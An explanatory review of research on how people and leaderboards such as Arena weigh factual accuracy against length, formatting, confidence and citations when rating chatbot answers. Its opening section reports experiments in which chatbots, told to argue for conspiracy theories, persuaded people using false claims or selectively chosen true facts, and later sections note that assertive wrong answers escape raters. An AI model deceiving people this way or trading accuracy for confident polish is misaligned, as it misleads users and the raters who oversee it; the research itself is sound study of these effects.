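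In the first two experiments, the chatbot moved people about as far towards the theory when it argued for it as away from the theory when it argued against it. About a quarter of its claims for the theories were false, but this didn't seem to put people off. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84). They also found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information, and they thought the two were about equally unbiased.

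The difference in argument strength is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the misleading chatbot would give its arguments the higher rating roughly 59 times in 100. The difference also has an explanation that has little to do with truth. People had picked theories they found at least partly believable, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them and the truthful one disagreed. A fairer test of whether people can detect falsehood would have the truthful chatbot agree with them half the time.

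The paper is inconsistent about which chatbot participants liked more. According to its summary of all four experiments, they rated the chatbot that argued against the theories more favourably, by 0.23 standard deviations, with a gap of 0.09 for trust. This is probably a wording error, because the gaps in the first two experiments were about the same size but favoured the misleading chatbot, and the abstract and discussion both describe that chatbot as better liked.

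In the third experiment, instructing the chatbot to use only true claims cut the misleading effect by about two thirds. The effect shrank because the chatbot argued less effectively, not because readers got better at spotting errors. In about 15% of conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Otherwise, it had weaker material. Even so, belief in the theories rose. In the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations in the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points, almost as much as in the other three quarters. A chatbot can mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, and a reader who checked each fact would find nothing wrong.

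The fourth experiment used four of the leading models of early 2026, and the researchers told them to argue for the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. The other three complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were both persuasive, but 89% of Gemini's misleading claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's.

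Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the misleading chatbot's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This fits the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people's trust fell sharply once they learned that an answer was wrong.

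The biggest advantage was in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation arguing against the theory, the percentage who would publish a supporting post fell by 24 points, and the percentage who would publish an opposing one rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. The percentage willing to post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

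This gap probably has more to do with caution about what to say in public than with people sensing something wrong with the misleading arguments, because it was just as large among people whose own belief hadn't moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Costello and colleagues mention that sharing false content can damage a person's reputation. Voting for a false answer on Arena carries no such risk, so there is little reason to expect the same caution there.

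### Why polish works and checking is rare

People treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

Knowing the facts doesn't fully protect people from false statements that are easy to take in. Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that people rated false statements as truer when they had seen them before, even if they knew the correct answer. One such statement was that the short pleated skirt Scots wear is called a "sari". The *Lord of the Rings* fans may have had a similar problem, although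 a chatbot's fluency involves much more than legible print.

Polish is a reasonably good sign of accuracy when the writer is human. A person who can write three clear, detailed paragraphs about a blood pressure drug has usually learned something about it, and someone who is bluffing tends to be vague. A chatbot can write the same three paragraphs whether or not it has the facts right, so polish is a much weaker sign of accuracy in its answers. Readers have had only a few years to get used to this.

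Readers can check an answer, but that takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. People were less likely to accept its mistakes when an explanation made its answers easy to check, or when they earned more money for a correct solution. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

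Checking a chatbot's claims can take a long time. The conversations in the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues contained about 35 claims each, of which 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory. At two minutes per claim, checking those would take about 25 minutes, and some claims take far longer. Hardly anyone would do that before choosing between two answers on a website, especially since they earn nothing for choosing correctly.

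### Warnings, buttons and honest doubt

*Fakes of Varying Shades* found that warnings helped to some extent. People who had seen a warning about possible inaccuracies rated the fabricated answers as less accurate, without becoming noticeably more suspicious of the genuine ones. This difference matters because a warning that lowered trust in every answer would make people more sceptical without improving their judgment.

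A warning was less effective in Liao and Sundar's experiment, where a small icon indicating that the information might be wrong didn't reduce trust in the chatbot among the participants who saw it. An icon is easy to ignore, and these participants were asking a health assistant a question, whereas those in the other experiment were asked to rate accuracy. A warning may work mainly on people who are already thinking about whether an answer is true.

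Other participants in Liao and Sundar's experiment got a button that let them check whether evidence supported the chatbot's claims. Some were required to click it, and about half of those who had a choice clicked it. Trust fell only among the people who clicked.

Part of that fall may come from who chose to click, since people who are already suspicious are more likely to press an optional button and would have trusted the chatbot less anyway. The compulsory button avoids this problem but annoys users. The experiment also used only false claims, so checking could only show that the chatbot was wrong. It couldn't test whether checking also makes people trust correct answers more, as a good verification tool should.

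What people use to check an answer also matters. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of search results, a model's explanation or both. When they got a claim wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had only the model's explanation were less confident in their wrong judgments than those with search results, but they were also less confident in their correct ones. The time people took was only weakly correlated with their accuracy, at about 0.1.

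A chatbot could help readers judge its answers by saying how sure it is. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations that began with "I am not sure" made readers much less confident than those that began with "I am sure". The researchers then analyzed only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations had been.

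The readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, though, since knowing that an answer may be wrong doesn't tell you the right one. They also estimated only whether answers were correct and weren't asked which ones they liked. In a vote, a chatbot that admits doubt may well lose, as admissions of ignorance usually did in *Fool Me, Fool Me*.

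## How much do accuracy and style each count in a rating?

People rate an answer lower when it contains a factual error. But in the studies that have measured this, they lowered their ratings far more for a refusal, and crowdworkers lowered theirs more for a short answer than for a badly wrong one. Researchers work this out by listing each answer's features and estimating how much each one raises or lowers the rating. There is probably no general split, such as 30% accuracy and 70% style, because the weights depend on what people were reading and how many of the errors they noticed.

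### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose one group of people rates 900 answers from 1 to 5, and another group marks which faults each answer has. A regression finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the ratings with a formula like this:

rating = b − w₁ × refusal − w₂ × factual error − w₃ × repetition − ...

Each fault counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. b is the expected rating of an answer with no faults, and each w is the number of points a fault takes off. With invented values of 3.8 for b, 1.5 for w₁ and 0.2 for w₂, an answer whose only fault is refusing should score about 2.3, and one whose only fault is a factual error should score about 3.6. Faults often occur together, but the regression can still separate their effects as long as some answers have one fault without the other.

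A weight of 0.2 for factual errors could mean that every rater noticed the error and took off a fifth of a point. It could also mean that one rater in ten noticed and took off two points, while the rest saw nothing wrong. The weight alone doesn't show whether raters miss errors or notice them but don't much mind.

### Refusals cost more than factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, applied this method to 900 texts, most written by four models and the rest human-written references. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or answered a how-to question. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten faults, and a different group rated the texts from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought was important.

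The researchers used a Lasso regression, which sets a fault's weight to zero unless including it improves the fit enough. Six of the ten faults kept some weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misstating something in the user's request lowered them much less. The other four faults, including harmful content and bad grammar, occurred in less than 1% of the texts, so their zero weights don't mean that raters wouldn't mind them.

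Factual errors may also have a low weight because many raters didn't know about them, rather than because they didn't care. The workers who marked faults had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers who gave the ratings didn't.

The marks were also unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the workers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Unreliable marks make the estimated weights smaller. If half of the texts marked as false were accurate, the estimated penalty for an error would fall by about half, even if raters had penalized every real error.

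The workers' speed helps explain why the marks were unreliable. They earned 60p for checking a pair of texts for faults, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Hosking and colleagues also included texts that a model had written for a different prompt, to check that workers were paying attention. Workers correctly rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Their low opinion of the text seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts. This is a problem for datasets like *HelpSteer* that collect a separate correctness score, because that score may partly reflect how much the annotator liked the answer.

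Workers who had just gone through the list of faults gave overall ratings that followed the faults more closely than ratings from people who hadn't seen the list. So asking people to look for errors first can increase the weight they give to accuracy.

### Confident answers get away with more errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave models hidden instructions to write hesitantly or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 answers. They checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% when models were told to be hesitant.

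| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in about a third as many assertive answers as hesitant ones, while the authors found errors in twice as many assertive answers as hesitant ones. Even if every crowdworker mark was correct, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the false assertive answers and 57% of the false hesitant ones. These figures use the workers' combined verdicts, so a single worker may have noticed an error and been outvoted.

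The figures of 12.5% and 24.6% are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and found about six wrong answers in one and 14 in the other. They also knew what they were testing. The hesitant answers probably did contain fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The main finding doesn't depend on that difference, since crowdworkers would still have marked only a third as many errors in the assertive answers if both styles had contained errors equally often.

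Assertive answers also got better ratings. The correlation with overall quality was 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity, where 1 is a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't show whether confidence makes an answer seem good or whether good answers seem confident. The wording of the question is also a problem, because workers were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a persuasive answer is almost by definition one the reader thinks is good.

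The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect. Answers written under the instruction to be hesitant got the worst ratings, while the instruction to be assertive raised ratings only slightly. Hesitancy seems to have lowered ratings more than assertiveness raised them, although the hesitant answers also said less.

The paper ends by comparing Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, and Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. Where the two models' answers had similar quality ratings, Llama 2's were more assertive. RLHF may therefore have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

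Hosking and colleagues rightly call this preliminary, since the models differ in size, maker and training data, and both had learned from people's preferences. Llama 2 also changed its tone more when instructed to. Asked how to make sloe gin, it advised against trying without proper knowledge, but when told to be assertive, it called the drink a classic and offered to guide the user through the recipe. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere, whose model was the more modest in the comparison.

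### Planting the errors

In the first experiment, the errors were ones the models had made on their own, so answers with errors could also have been worse in other ways. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by adding errors deliberately. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct and others had factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions.

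They compared every kind of answer with every other on every question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1. Twenty "expert" annotators, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The label did not require knowledge of the subjects. The scores below use the chess rating scale and start at 1,000. All the answers are about 100 words long except those in the last row.

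| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Cutting a correct answer in half lowered the crowd's score for it by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by 66. If a tie counts as half a win, these scores imply that the crowd would choose a long correct answer over a long one with three major errors about 59 times in 100, and would choose the long one with errors over a short correct one about 58 times in 100.

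These errors were easy to notice. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Many of the workers probably weren't reading closely. Their choices also hardly matched the experts' choices, with an agreement of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance. A worker who barely reads two answers can still see which is longer, so the crowd's scores may show more about how closely the workers read than about how people who had read both answers would weigh truth against length.

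The experts took off 270 points for major errors and 133 for brevity. Each kind of answer came up only about 33 times in their sample, so a gap of 100 points could be due to chance, but a gap of 270 is unlikely to be. According to the paper's abstract, answers with factual errors did better than short or ungrammatical ones. In the crowd's ratings, this was true even of answers with major errors, though they beat the ungrammatical ones by only 10 points. The experts ranked answers with one minor error above both the short and the ungrammatical answers, but ranked those with major errors below both.

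Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This didn't help the crowd, who gave short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955. It did help GPT-4, which had preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, by 1,206 points to 1,096, when it gave a single verdict. When it judged only accuracy, it preferred the short correct answers, by 1,158 to 993.

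Wu and Aji published the study at a conference in 2025, but the two model judges date from 2023, so their results are little evidence of how current ones behave. The human results are less dated because the researchers chose the errors. The models that Hosking and colleagues used are just as old, and no published study seems to have repeated their assertiveness experiment with current models. Newer models' mistakes are mostly subtler than the Floga error, so there is no obvious reason to expect crowdworkers to catch a larger share of them.

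*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar regression but tries to separate which differences judges detect from how much those differences affect their choices. It had 21 language models pick the better answer in 50,013 pairs and separately compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. It then estimated how much each attribute counted in each model's choices.

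When two models picked different winners, they still agreed on about 86% of the attribute comparisons. Often they had identified the same differences but weighted them differently. One model, Gemma 3 27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness. But in these cases the two models agreed only 64% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate. That figure is low partly because two judges who disagree about the facts will often pick different winners. In a test with seven people and 23 pairs, the participants also agreed more about attributes than about winners, but the test is too small to show how people in general weigh accuracy.

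### How Arena adjusts for style

Votes on Arena come without any marks for errors, so nobody can run the regression from the first experiment on them directly. But a program can count words and headings. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, used such counts to introduce style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains the method, which works like this:

1. For each vote, count four things in both answers: the length in tokens (words or pieces of words), the headings, the bold passages and the lists.
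2. Turn each count into a relative difference by dividing the gap between the two answers by their total, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The two-r's answer is so much longer than "Three." that the difference is close to 1, the maximum.
3. Rescale the four differences so that their effects are comparable, and call them z₁ to z₄.
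4. Add them to the Bradley–Terry formula, each with a weight γ that is the same for every model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

5. Find the values of r and γ that make the actual votes most likely, and rank the models by r.

This works because a model's answers aren't always longer than its opponents'. If a model tends to win with the longer answer and lose with the shorter one, the fit attributes more of its wins to length. If it wins just as often either way, its r stays high.

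Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer that is one unit longer on the rescaled measure has a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%, a gain of about 43 points on the chess scale. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists and some of the effect of length was attributed to them. The weight of any feature in a regression like this can include the effect of something that wasn't measured.

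The adjustment moved several models a long way. Ties are common in these rankings, so several models can share a rank.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
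| Grok 2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, dropped sharply, which suggests that much of their appeal came from long, well-formatted answers. The announcement also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model's overall rank didn't change.

These models are all out of date, but Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In August 2025, it made the version without style control the default for search because style seemed to affect votes differently there. Arena didn't say how, but search answers come with citations, which may also sway voters.

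Arena now uses the same technique to correct for influences other than style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each of these effects to the formula.

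### Newer votes show the same taste for length

The preference for longer answers extends beyond the models of 2024. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, repeated the analysis for Arena in April 2025 and found a weight of 0.238 for length, almost the same as before. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covered votes from April to July of that year, found that the style weights had stayed fairly stable.

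Chen and colleagues also had a model label the tone of each answer and added tone and emoji counts to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some people ask chatbots to insult them. But the weights for tone were small compared with the weight for length, and emojis made almost no difference. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

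Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found a similar pattern on its own chat platform, where users compare answers during ordinary conversations. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Claude Sonnet 4 from fifth to third.

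A large effect in extreme cases can still explain little about most votes. In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena votes from 11 features of style and tone, without using the meaning of the answers. The predictions scored about 66% on the kind of measure Steyvers and colleagues used for readers, where guessing scores 50%. They scored 58.5% when the two models had similar overall win rates.

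Liu's conclusion that Arena has become a beauty pageant at the top of the leaderboard is much too strong. A score of 58.5% is not far above guessing. Knowing which models were competing gave a score of only 53% in these close matchups, as expected, because Liu had picked models that win about equally often. Two equally good models can still give one good answer and one bad answer to the same question, and the longer answer may be the better one.

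Accuracy doesn't account for everything that style leaves unexplained. Liu's measure of fit was 0.044, where 0 means that style doesn't help to predict votes at all. Liu takes this to mean that about 96% of the variation is due to other things, which include accuracy but also personal taste, the voter's mood, features nobody measured and careless clicking.

### Style control can remove accuracy too

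Longer answers are sometimes more accurate. On a maths problem, a model that writes out its working may make fewer mistakes and so win more votes. The regression attributes part of this advantage to length, and style control then removes that part from the model's score, even though some of it came from being right. LMSYS gives this example and says that measuring the effect of length itself would require randomised trials.

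Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Sometimes it is one, because some models spend extra time reasoning before they answer, and the Claude models did better on hard questions with this reasoning than without it. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. That adjustment may have removed the effect of some users' mistaken faith in slow answers, but it may also have removed some of the real advantage that reasoning gave the model.

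Style control can also fail to remove some of style's effect. The original version has no term for assertiveness, which made errors harder to notice in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. A model can therefore still benefit from sounding certain when it is wrong, as long as its answers aren't longer or more heavily formatted than its rivals'. Adding more features helps only if a program can measure them, and each one again risks removing something useful.

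A style-controlled score estimates how often people would prefer a model's answers if the competing answers had the same length and formatting. If two models are asked how many r's are in "strawberry" and answer in identical layouts, one with "two" and the other with "three", all four style terms are zero. Style control then makes no correction to that vote, and a voter who doesn't count the letters can still pick the wrong answer.

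## When claims and citations are checked, do the votes follow the facts?

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how accurate the model's claims were. It reported this in *Factuality in the Arena* in July 2026, after labelling more than two million claims from its users' conversations as likely true or false. Studies of citations have more mixed results. Members of the public favoured answers with more citations even when the cited pages had nothing to do with the claims, while researchers voting on scientific answers favoured citations that supported the claims.

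### How Arena turns claims into a ranking

Checking claims by hand is slow, so Arena has software do it. The process works like this:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles, its name for a prompt with two competing answers. For the launch it used about 130,000 battles from its text site and 40,000 from Search Arena, where models can search the web.
2. Software splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A claim about a president's age stays in. A claim that the president is doing a good job drops out, and so do the details of an invented story.
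3. Automated agents search for evidence on each claim and give a probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities to fit a separate set of claims with verified labels.
4. The software averages the probabilities for each answer, which gives two numbers, t_A and t_B. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, and a bigger gap makes for a clearer win:

outcome for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B) / τ))

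An outcome of 0.5 is a tie, and an outcome close to 1 is a clear win for A. The number τ sets how much a given gap matters, and Arena chose it so that the factuality outcomes vary about as much as the votes do.

In the strawberry example, "Three." makes one true claim, so its average is close to 1. The two-r's answer claims that *straw* has one r, that *berry* has one and that the whole word has two. Only the first claim is true, so the answer's average is about 0.33 and it loses by a wide margin. If it had also given seven true facts about growing strawberries, its average would have risen to 0.8, even though it would still have gotten the question wrong. Every claim counts equally, so a mistake on the main point lowers the average as much as a mistake in an aside.

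An answer with no checkable claims can't lose to one that has them. It ties if the other answer's claims are true on the whole and wins if they are false on the whole. In about 24% of text battles, neither answer contains a checkable claim, so Arena counts only the vote.

Finally, Arena looks for one set of Bradley–Terry scores that fits the votes and the factuality outcomes together. It chooses the scores that make this total as small as possible:

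total misfit = (1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality outcomes

Arena also adds a small term that discourages extreme scores. The weight w on factuality is 0.25, so as a rough guide, a model that would score 1,500 on votes alone and 1,400 on factuality alone ends up near 1,475.

This 25% weight is a compromise. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena says it is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while still respecting what people like. Unlike style control, this method looks for errors directly, but Arena acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and that a detailed answer that is 90% true may help someone more than a very short one that is entirely true. At launch, the default ranking still ignored factuality, so visitors had to switch the new one on.

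### How far to trust the labels

The agents' probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 80% of the claims they rate as 80% likely to be true are true. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the agents can tell true claims from false ones. About 87% of the claims in text battles were found to be true, so a program that gave every claim a probability of 87% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which claims were true.

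Arena's announcement gives no figure for how often the labels match the verdicts of human fact-checkers. Even a low error rate would matter, because most claims are true. If the agents wrongly marked 5% of true claims as false, those mistakes would make up about a third of all claims marked false.

Mistakes by the checking agents do little harm to a ranking if they affect all models equally, but they do more harm if they mostly affect certain kinds of claims. For example, a model that offers many obscure details might lose points because the agents can't find a web page that confirms them. The agents may also share some mistaken beliefs with the models they check.

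With those cautions, 87% of the checkable claims in text answers were true, as were 89% of those in search answers. Text answers averaged five such claims each and search answers nearly ten. If errors were spread randomly across answers, about half of the text answers with five claims would contain at least one error. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Models did best on mathematical tasks and worst on legal and government ones, though the differences between subjects were small.

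### Which models gain and which lose

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality went up. Models from the same company mostly moved in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceX's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily, and most open-source models fell too.

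Newer models weren't always more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained its most accurate Opus model until version 4.8 came out. xAI's Grok 4 did well, and the Grok 4.1 models did much worse. Later versions recovered, though one of them, Grok 4.3, was far less popular with voters.

Preference scores rose over time for nearly every company, but Arena reports that "OpenAI is the only provider steadily improving factuality at the same time." Arena also found less steady improvement at two other companies. SpaceX's recent models had improved, and Meta had made a large jump between the first Muse Spark and version 1.1, though it still trailed the other leading companies. Anthropic's and Google's factuality stayed about the same for a year, especially when their models could search the web.

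OpenAI's progress on accuracy didn't put it at the top of the ordinary ranking. In August 2026, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking with 1,508 points, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 18th with 1,482. Despite the difference in rank, a gap of 26 points means that voters would pick the Claude model over OpenAI's only about 54 times in 100.

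Another test of factual knowledge ranked the companies differently. Expansión's *ChatGPT, Claude o Gemini* (2026) published scores from March on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index runs from −100 to 100. It adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14. OpenAI's highest-scoring model, GPT-5.3, scored 10, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 6.

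The two results are compatible. The Artificial Analysis index rewards knowledge. Arena's method measures the average truth of the claims a model makes, and a model that makes true claims only ties with an opponent that makes none. A model with broad knowledge could still pad its everyday answers with small errors. The two tests also used different questions and were run several months apart, with new models released in between. Arena's finding about OpenAI therefore applies to Arena's measure and isn't a general ranking of companies by truthfulness.

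### What the weak correlation means

Arena describes votes and factuality as largely independent. One of its explanations is that a refusal contains no false claims but loses votes, which fits the experiments in which people rejected admissions of ignorance. Another is that a long answer full of facts looks thorough and wins votes, but contains more claims that could be wrong.

The correlation compares models, so it can't show whether voters notice errors. A company that trains a better model usually improves its knowledge, writing and layout together, so popular models could be somewhat more accurate even if no voter ever checked a fact. Voters may also care about errors more than the weak correlation suggests. They may forgive a wrong date in an aside but vote against a wrong answer to their question, while Arena's average counts both errors equally.

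A more direct test would count how often the answer with the more accurate claims also won the vote in individual battles. Arena could do this because it has both a vote and a factuality outcome for roughly 100,000 text battles, but the announcement doesn't include the result.

In February 2026, Arena was testing a "Verify Claims" button that runs an automated check on the claims in an answer (*Arena Experiments: Fact Checker*, Arena, 2026). Some voters may therefore now see a fact-check before they choose. Comparing the votes of people who pressed the button with those of people who didn't could help show whether fact-checks affect votes, though people who press it are probably more careful to begin with.

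### What the public rewards in a citation

Citations offer a simpler test, because readers can use them to check a claim without knowing the subject. An early study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), found that the answers people considered most useful had the least reliable citations. The study put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search tools. Crowdworkers rated how useful each answer seemed, then opened the cited pages and judged whether they supported the claims.

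| Tool | Usefulness, out of 5 | Citations that supported their claim | Sentences fully supported by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between the first two columns of figures is −0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four tools whose usefulness ratings differ by about a quarter of a point. If usefulness and reliability were unrelated, four tools would still give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

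The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Bing Chat often copied sentences from the pages it cited, so its citations supported its claims even when the sentences didn't answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, which raters were right to find unhelpful. Liu and colleagues also warn that a citation can support a false claim, since web pages contain mistakes. Still, raters found YouChat the most useful even though its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine.

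The later study *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in the first seven weeks of Arena's site for models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers downloaded more than 20,000 pages cited in about 780 conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. Human experts checked some of these judgements.

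The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry formula, just as style control adds length. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. An answer with an extra unit of either kind should win about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

This suggests that many voters reacted to the presence of citations without opening them. But length may explain part of both effects, as with the weight for lists in style control, because longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. If contradicting citations were rare, 780 conversations may have been too few to measure their effect, which could explain why none was found. And an irrelevant citation doesn't make the claim false, since a model can state a true fact and attach the wrong link to it.

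Answers that cited programming sites, blogs and social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. After looking at some of the losing answers, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent news. One person asking about sports, for example, preferred an answer based on a more current news report.

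The same study also has evidence that votes reward better information. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary text site, and turned off inline citations so that they couldn't influence voters. The two versions did about equally well over all 544 battles, but voters favoured the one with search on factual questions. On Search Arena, a version without search lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties, and did worst on factual questions.

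These voters tended to pick the better-informed model on questions where information mattered most. They may have noticed that one answer was out of date, or they may have liked the precise dates and figures that a search provides.

### Researchers voting on scientific answers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, and found a different pattern. They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. By January 2026 the site had more than 20,000 votes. In each comparison, both models worked from the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and the site removed bold and bullet formatting before showing the answers.

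The team had OpenAI's o4-mini label the citations in a sample of 3,000 votes. Irrelevant and contradicting citations formed one group, so they share a single weight.

| What an answer has more of | Weight on Search Arena (public) | Weight on SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
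| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |

Researchers tended to vote for answers whose citations supported the text and against those whose citations didn't, but the effects were modest. An extra unit of supporting citations gave an answer about a 54% chance of winning, and an extra unit of non-supporting citations gave it about a 46% chance.

The researchers' votes were also fairly consistent. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Three of the paper's authors also reviewed votes from the wider scientific community and judged 12 of 133 (9%) to be wrong and another 23 debatable. This review isn't independent, since the authors did it themselves, and they set aside 17 votes on subjects they didn't know well enough.

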